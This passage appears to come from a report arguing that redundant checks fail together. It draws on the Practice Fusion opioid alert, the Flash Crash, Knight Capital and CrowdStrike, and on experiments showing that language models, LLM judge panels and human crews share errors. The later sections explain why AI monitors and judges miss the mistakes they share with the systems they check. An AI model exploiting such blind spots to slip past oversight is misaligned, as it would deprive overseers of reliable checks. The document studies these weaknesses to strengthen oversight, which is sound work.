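To see how a shift can be invisible to every doctor and obvious in total, suppose that a doctor sees 400 patients in pain each year and prescribes an extended-release opioid to 5% of them. An alert then raises the rate to 5.1%, or one more patient in every thousand. The doctor's yearly total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

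√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4.

| | One doctor | 100,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions a year without the alert | 20 | 2,000,000 |
| Added by the alert | 0.4 | 40,000 |
| Standard deviation from chance | 4.4 | about 1,400 |
| Time until the shift is twice the standard deviation | about 475 years | less than 2 days |

A single doctor could normally write anywhere from 12 to 28 prescriptions a year, and the alert adds less than half a prescription a year. Real prescribing varies more than this, so both times in the table are too short. National trends could also hide the increase, especially in years when doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids. An analyst would need to compare doctors who saw the alert with similar doctors who did not.

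Practice Fusion was in the best position to do that, but it was also taking the money. In June 2016, after a Purdue doctor raised concerns about the project's commercial aims, Purdue changed the analysis plan so that it no longer measured any increase in prescriptions, but left the alert unchanged. Purdue's marketers still wanted that information, and in December Practice Fusion told them privately that there had been a general shift towards extended-release opioids.

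The companies gave the public a different impression with a symposium poster showing that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not analyse actual prescriptions. The alert had also led doctors to write many more plans. If the total rose by more than about 64%, more plans listed opioids than before, even though the share fell.

A large effect in one place is much easier to notice. In the case against Purdue, prosecutors describe a Nevada doctor who prescribed such high doses that a pharmacy manager complained to one of Purdue's sales representatives. The manager said people called the doctor the "Candyman" and that everyone at pharmacists' meetings cringed at the name. People noticed, but the prescriptions continued. Purdue suspended its sales visits to the doctor in August 2010, resumed them 14 months later, and never reported the doctor to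 the authorities.

### How it came to light

More than a dozen people at the two companies dealt with the alert, and several had doubts. In 2014 a colleague warned a Practice Fusion salesperson that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications. In April 2016 Purdue's doctor noted that the project could increase opioid use and "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the alert that December, but the material Practice Fusion supplied for the legal review did not disclose the alert's commercial purpose.

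These people knew a good deal about where the influence came from, and it continued anyway. Prosecutors do not mention anyone who went to the authorities, though a sceptic would count each of these people as a possible witness.

Prosecutors in Vermont began the investigation in early 2017 to examine a different question, whether the software met the requirements for federal certification, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena*. JD Supra lists four demands and subpoenas from March 2017 to January 2019, followed by a grand jury subpoena in March 2019.

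Prosecutors write in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) that Practice Fusion told them several times it had found nothing troubling. It did not disclose the deal even after they had asked for documents about Purdue. Late in 2018 they took part of the inquiry undercover. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. By then the opioid alert had been running for 33 months, including about two years after the first inquiry. A former Practice Fusion sales executive later admitted to deleting hundreds of relevant files from his laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

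In January 2020, the company agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeiture of the $959,700 from Purdue, and $118,642,000 in civil settlements. The settlements also covered claims about false certification and thirteen other sponsored alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* stresses that those claims remain allegations, since Practice Fusion admitted only to the opioid deal.

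The settlement added a check by requiring an outside overseer to approve any future sponsored alert. Within two years, in August 2021, prosecutors warned Practice Fusion that it might be in breach of the agreement because the overseer had resigned and the company had not replaced it. They also alleged that the company had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses. The U.S. Department of Justice and the company settled the matter by letter the next year.

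### How far the case carries over

In the argument from friction and redundancy, each trained professional counts as a separate obstacle. The doctors using Practice Fusion's software worked in different clinics with different patients, and each prescription needed its own decision. But they all used the same software, so one hidden choice by the supplier reached them all.

The alert left each doctor's judgement mostly intact and moved some decisions slightly in the same direction, unlike the shared causes in the beta factor model. Adding more doctors would not have diluted this influence, because twice as many using the software would have written roughly twice as many additional prescriptions. Experiments on automation bias give a better idea than this case does of how far people defer to a machine's advice.

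The influence in this case was human and commercial, not an AI system's own aim, and it left emails and a contract for investigators to find. A hidden error in an AI system might leave no such records, because nobody would have agreed to it. Practice Fusion's menu was also the same for every patient, so anyone who suspected it could compare it with the CDC's guidelines. Zimmerman, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, notes that clinicians increasingly rely on AI-driven tools of this kind and warns that fraudulent actors could manipulate pop-up alerts. If such a tool wrote new advice for each patient, investigators would have no single text to inspect, though its supplier could still test it on standard cases.

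It is hard to tell how common such schemes are. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* lists six records vendors that have settled with the government, and only Practice Fusion's case involved influencing prescriptions. Such schemes may be rare, or investigators may seldom find them.

The harm is uncertain too. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, a commentary on the settlement, attributes "untold human harm" to the alert. Serious harm is likely when doctors write tens of thousands of extra prescriptions for addictive drugs, but nobody has established how many patients died, if any.

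The sceptic's best reply is probably that each extra prescription can harm a patient whatever other doctors decide, whereas a war usually needs many officials to agree. Suppose ten officials each have an independent 50% chance of approving an attack, and a biased system raises this to 51%. The chance that all ten approve rises from 0.098% to 0.119%, which is about a fifth higher but still very small. Small shared biases therefore seem more dangerous for slow harms like addiction than for a sudden attack, though they could matter more in an international crisis where the decision is already close.

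## The 2010 Flash Crash and the brakes added afterwards

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and then recovered, lasted about half an hour, compared with 33 months for Practice Fusion's opioid alert. The steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes. Traders could see prices collapsing, so the crash is a test of whether people who notice a problem have time to act on it. The trading programs were simple by today's standards and the harm was financial, so the crash is evidence about speed more than about what AI can do.

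### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The main account of the crash is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, unfilled buy orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

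At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The contracts sold in about 20 minutes. The company had sold a similar amount once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

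| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
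| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, a few of them to one cent. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Their trading raised the volume, and the sell program sold faster when volume rose. But much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. In the seconds before the pause, these firms traded 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Under the 9% rule, the program would sell another 2,400 contracts in response to that volume alone.

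A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, triggered the pause. The safeguard stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far. For five seconds traders could enter or cancel orders but not complete a trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. Nobody had to decide to stop trading or know why the price was falling. The pause ended the spiral even though the sell program that had set it off kept running, selling its remaining contracts, about 40,000, over the next six minutes while prices were rising.

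Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically, and people then had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether their data was wrong, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, and a few traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Each withdrawal was a sensible precaution, but together they left hardly any buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes as low as one cent.

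The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own brake for individual shares, but it covered only that exchange. CME Group, the CME's parent company, describes three companies whose shares the NYSE slowed trading in. Orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and shares in one of the three, Accenture, traded at a cent.

### Whether fast traders caused the fall

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account that traded the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before. High-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an early version of the paper that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response made prices more volatile.

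That seems the most reasonable reading. The fast traders may still have contributed to the crash even though their trading pattern did not change, because a rule that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when buyers are scarce. Since the pattern was unchanged, someone monitoring each firm for unusual behaviour might have found nothing to report. The joint report reached a similar view, but its staff had drawn partly on these researchers' preliminary analysis, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

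### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a fault at one broker, Knight Capital, did lasting damage. Knight's trading made up about 10% of the volume in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm was updating its router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges.

The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the feature. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On the eighth server, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when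 an order was complete.

The router generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

An internal system at Knight began emailing staff at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

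After the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop any orders. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after trading began, much as exercise data had reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

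### Stopping before diagnosing

Human supervision failed differently in the two cases. On 6 May, events moved too fast for anyone to diagnose the problem, and regulators did not publish their full findings until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. At Knight, warnings went unread for 89 minutes. Staff then knew for another 45 minutes that something was wrong, but they spent that time trying to repair the router while it was still sending orders.

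Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without correctly diagnosing the fault, but they needed guidance on when to do so, and the SEC found that Knight had none. Disconnecting it would have left customers' orders unfilled, and a technician who expects to find the fault within a minute or two will be reluctant to do that.

Defense One (2015) is more optimistic. It contrasts the Flash Crash with Petrov's false alarm and argues that keeping a person involved in an autonomous weapon's decisions provides a "human circuit breaker". But Knight had many people involved, and they did not prevent its losses. A person can act as a circuit breaker only with enough time, a working switch, and a clear understanding of when to use it.

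### Putting friction back

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that people can restore friction where automation has removed it. Regulators did so within weeks of the Flash Crash. From June 2010, a 10% move in an S&P 500 share within five minutes triggered a five-minute pause in trading that share on every US exchange, so orders could no longer move to an exchange that was still trading it.

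Exchanges later adopted price bands, known as "limit up/limit down". A band moves with the recent price and blocks only trades outside it. With a 5% band, a share at $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, so it cannot sell for a cent. If the price gets stuck at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop all trading at once. The exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, but they halted trading only once before 2020, in 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010. Under the revised rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. The main indices were already down more than 4% when the Flash Crash took off another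 5–6%, so today's 7% threshold would probably have stopped it.

The revised breakers were first triggered in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the details.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
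| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

Each time, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Price quotes soon became steadier. The working group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended, although the group was made up of the exchanges that run the mechanism, advised by large trading firms. The market closed below the level that had triggered the halt on three of the four days. This was consistent with the breaker working, because it only gives investors time to think, and they had real news to react to.

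Other researchers also mostly favour the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts helped to stabilize the market overall. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back before an expected halt, whereas one worry is that they will rush to sell and so trigger it. MIT Sloan reports a less favourable result from a model by the economist Hui Chen and his co-authors, which suggests that having a circuit breaker generally lowers prices. Chen also questioned whether so many halts were necessary during a genuine economic shock.

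Although March 2020 was a good test of how the brakes operate, it was a poor test of whether they protect against hidden faults, because everybody knew why prices were falling. The Flash Crash is better evidence of that protection, since the five-second pause worked while the cause was still unknown. Newer versions of that pause are still in use. The brokerage Interactive Brokers describes several in stock index futures on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about tariffs.

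Brakes can also share a weakness. The market-wide circuit breakers all relied on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, and the working group recommended that a separate organization maintain a second calculation.

Knight's failure shows that designed friction may exist only on paper. When Knight failed, an SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, but it did not consider in its review what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

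### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks something like a flash crash could happen in war. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces would react to one another too fast for commanders to control. He points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers used in markets. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that rivalry makes the problem worse, because an army facing a faster opponent may feel obliged to automate even if it does not trust the machines.

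The feedback is similar in markets and military systems. On 6 May 2010, each trading program did more or less what its owner had built it to do, but hardly any of the owners wanted the combined result. Military systems would probably be harder to predict, since rival states hide how theirs work and cannot test them against each other beforehand.

War moves more slowly than trading, which helps the sceptic. A trading order takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, but ships and aircraft have to travel. A flash war would need forces already within range and systems with permission to fire. Scharre himself says that machines now control only a narrow part of warfare, mainly defence against incoming missiles, and that the wider change could take decades. But well before then, commanders can lose time for checking if AI-supported targeting speeds up their decisions, as the strike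 on the Minab school illustrates.

Recovery is much harder in war. A crash tends to reverse because cheap shares attract buyers, whereas an attack tends to provoke another. The exchanges were also able to cancel more than 20,000 of the worst trades after the market closed on 6 May, which is not possible with a missile strike.

The most important difference is that an exchange can stop all traders at once, so none loses an advantage by stopping, whereas rival states have no common authority that can do this. To address this problem, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton suggest in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* that treaties should require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. It would respond to a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, by pausing or scaling back attacks while leaving surveillance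 running.

They acknowledge that an aggressor might achieve its aims without setting off the breaker. Verification looks like an even bigger obstacle, because each side would have to trust that the other's software contained a working breaker that nobody had switched off. The winning side would have a strong reason to dispute the measurements.

A state could build pauses into its own forces without a treaty, as trading firms had done before 2010. But pausing its defences may leave a state open to attack, a danger that a trading firm doesn't face when it withdraws from the market. The more promising brakes are those that a state can safely adopt alone, such as requiring a person's approval before an automated system fires across a border.

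Organizations can coordinate to some extent without a shared switch. In March 2020 the CME was not connected to the system that stopped share trading, so its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and halted their own market by hand about a minute after each circuit breaker tripped. A hotline between governments could work similarly. But the exchanges had rehearsed their halts, answered to regulators in the same country and all wanted an orderly market, and two armies exchanging fire would have none of these advantages.

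### People with the authority to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building friction into the companies that develop AI. It recommends a named person for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, and an outside supervisor with the authority to stop the work. Companies would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. The paper cites stock exchange trading halts as a model because people set the threshold in advance, when they were calm.

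Publishing the two times would show when checking had fallen behind, but would not by itself slow anything down. The proposal starts with publication alone and leaves binding contracts and laws for later.

Making named people responsible for decisions is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In March 2012, less than five months before Knight's failure, its chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's risk controls, relying on a report that eight senior employees had certified. All nine believed that the firm was complying with the rule. They were identifiable and accountable, but they depended on the same inadequate reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that a company should have to use its stop or test it in front of independent observers. A drill in disconnecting the router would probably have shown Knight's staff that they had no instructions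 for doing so.

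## Tests of whether checkers fail independently

The nine people who certified Knight Capital's risk controls had all relied on the same inadequate reviews. This case shows that checkers can share a weakness, but not how often they do. Experiments provide better evidence of frequency, because the researchers know the right answers and can count the errors that two checkers both miss. The experiments described here used student programmers, exam questions and a flight simulator rather than military staff, and they are mainly evidence about hidden error.

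### Two ways of being wrong together

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so both miss 1%. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, both miss 6%. For 1,000 errors, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent checkers | Correlated checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the error | 810 | 860 |
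| Only one catches it | 180 | 80 |
| Both miss it | 10 | 60 |

In both columns, each checker catches 900 of the 1,000 errors. A manager who tested the checkers one at a time would get the same results for both columns and could not tell how many errors get past both checkers.

One measure of the overlap is *error consistency*. It takes the share of cases in which two checkers are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected by chance:

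error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Error consistency is zero for independent checkers. For the correlated checkers in the table, the observed share is 0.92 and the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the error consistency is about 0.56.

This measure ignores what the wrong answers were. Suppose two analysts misidentify an ambulance in a blurred photograph. If one calls it a tank and the other a bus, their disagreement gives a supervisor a reason to look again. If both call it a tank, their mistake looks confirmed. Some researchers therefore measure how often two checkers give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. If that figure were 60% in the earlier example, 36 of the 60 joint errors would look confirmed and 24 would show up as disagreements.

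Two checkers who always choose the same wrong answer when both err would score high on this second measure, but they would still make a good pair if they rarely erred together. If there are only two possible answers, such as approve or reject, two checkers who are both wrong always agree.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have long hoped to get independence by asking separate teams to write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a simple missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same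 specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million simulated cases.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected under the researchers' formula for independent failures. In two of those cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

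The students had made the same mistakes without any contact. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

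Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They added that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had also found that the programs did not fail independently.

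In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about a 17-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to roughly 0.000001. Most of the theoretical benefit was therefore lost, but the remaining benefit was still large, which helps the sceptic's case. Knight and Leveson also counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed, so a system that could safely stop when its programs disagreed might do better.

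Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had taken the same shortcut, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

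Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would be about 173. Voting was therefore good at removing one program's unusual mistakes but much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

Experiments like these also can't establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson note that aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate directly, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that testing cannot justify assuming independence for failures this rare, and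 that the other arguments for it are too weak to do so. A sceptic who multiplies the checks' failure probabilities to get a tiny probability of catastrophe faces the same difficulty.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two collections of multiple-choice questions. The first, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models. Most of its questions had more options, so models picking at random would agree only about 13% of the time, but the actual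 rate was 42%.

Some wrong options are simply tempting, so models that agree on a wrong answer do not necessarily have anything in common. But the cause of the agreement matters little to someone relying on two models to check each other.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them.

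Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher CAPA scores with models from other developers. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice. For example, if two models both give option A 60% and option B 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

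Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Narayanan and Kapoor want AI systems to help detect deception by other AI systems. These results suggest such a monitor would be least reliable on the mistakes it shares with the system it monitors.

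Both papers rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, and the format seems to matter a good deal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 frontier models were all wrong at once. This hardly ever happened on some multiple-choice tests. It did happen on open-ended mathematics and coding problems, where the correlations between pairs of models understated its frequency by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. One set of difficult science questions followed the multiple-choice pattern when the models chose from a list and the open-ended pattern when they wrote their own answers. Real checking is often closer to the open-ended problems, since an analyst rarely gets a list of options that includes the truth.

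Running several copies of one model, as Timothy B. Lee's argument about copies might suggest, helps mostly with random mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Within a single run of the test, the errors of a model's separate attempts were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted its average error on each question. Asking the model repeatedly in the same way therefore reduces the random error but leaves the average error in place. Different models also tended to share these average errors, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 between models on the more robust measures.

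### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured what a panel of models adds to a single model. The panel had nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

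He converted the correlation into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more judges would barely help, because at that correlation the result never exceeds about 2.6.

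| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel did worse than its best member in three of the four tasks. A panel may still be a reasonable choice, since an organization would not usually know in advance which member is best, but it falls far short of the near-certainty that independent checkers would provide.

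All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main sentence pairs. If they had erred independently, this would be expected on fewer than one pair. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs in total, so about 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The 9% figure is probably the most useful one for anyone who feels reassured when several AI systems agree.

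The sentences were often ambiguous, and some "errors" may be defensible readings. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But even on those pairs, the nine model judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer most people gave was defined as correct.

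*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions with clearer answers. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### A second person at the controls

People who check automated systems can also fail together. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied this with students using a simple flight simulator. An automated aid announced events and told the students how to respond. The students knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right. The researchers counted an *omission error* when a student missed an event because the aid had not announced it, and a *commission error* when a student followed a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted.

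*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first compared students who had the aid with students who did not. Students with the aid did worse when it failed. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18, and they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

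Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Automation bias and errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 two-person crews and 48 people working alone. On average, the crews and individuals missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

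If two crew members had watched independently and either could speak up, they should have missed about 10% of the unannounced events instead of about 31%. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of that size, but perhaps not a small one. The second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Two people with nothing else to do might have done better, but staff in a real command post usually have other work too.

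Shirking, which Scott Sagan listed among the dangers of redundancy, may explain why the second person made no difference, though Skitka did not establish the reason. In the first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation.

Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it. This is worrying for hidden influence, because people can check a wrong instruction but have no reason to look for a problem when they receive no alert.

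Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested trust in AI by giving a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with decision support from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most.

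So an organization that gave its staff the same short introduction to AI might make them all overconfident at once. But the participants were members of the public, and trained officers with real responsibility may behave differently. Horowitz (2026), writing in the Texas National Security Review, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are also fairly hopeful. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, they examine incidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defences, and argue that better training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. But they warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

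### CrowdStrike's update

Organizations that never communicate can still fail together if they share a supplier, as the doctors using Practice Fusion's software did. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program its customers run to protect their computers, and about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that these were under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

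According to Candid.Technology, the underlying fault was that one part of the software required 21 inputs while another supplied 20. Several layers of validation and testing missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike had been sending out updates of the same type since March without such a failure. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on testing from March when it released the July update. Later releases therefore depended on the same tests and shared any gaps in them.

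CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the devices had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online. The outage is weak evidence about hidden influence, because customers could hardly overlook a crashed computer. But it shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can reach organizations that would otherwise count as separate checks. A subtler fault in an update could have reached the same machines without crashing them.

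### Making better use of imperfect checks

When the checkers are AI models, choosing ones that differ from one another seems to reduce shared failures a little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made their failures less correlated. The gain in reliability was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently, and it depended heavily on which models were combined. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. Models in the diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

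Buying checkers from different companies is a poor way to get ones that fail independently. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different families. When he kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.9. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives likely reasons, such as companies training on overlapping public text and testing against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation between checkers' errors directly, and again whenever a company updates a model.

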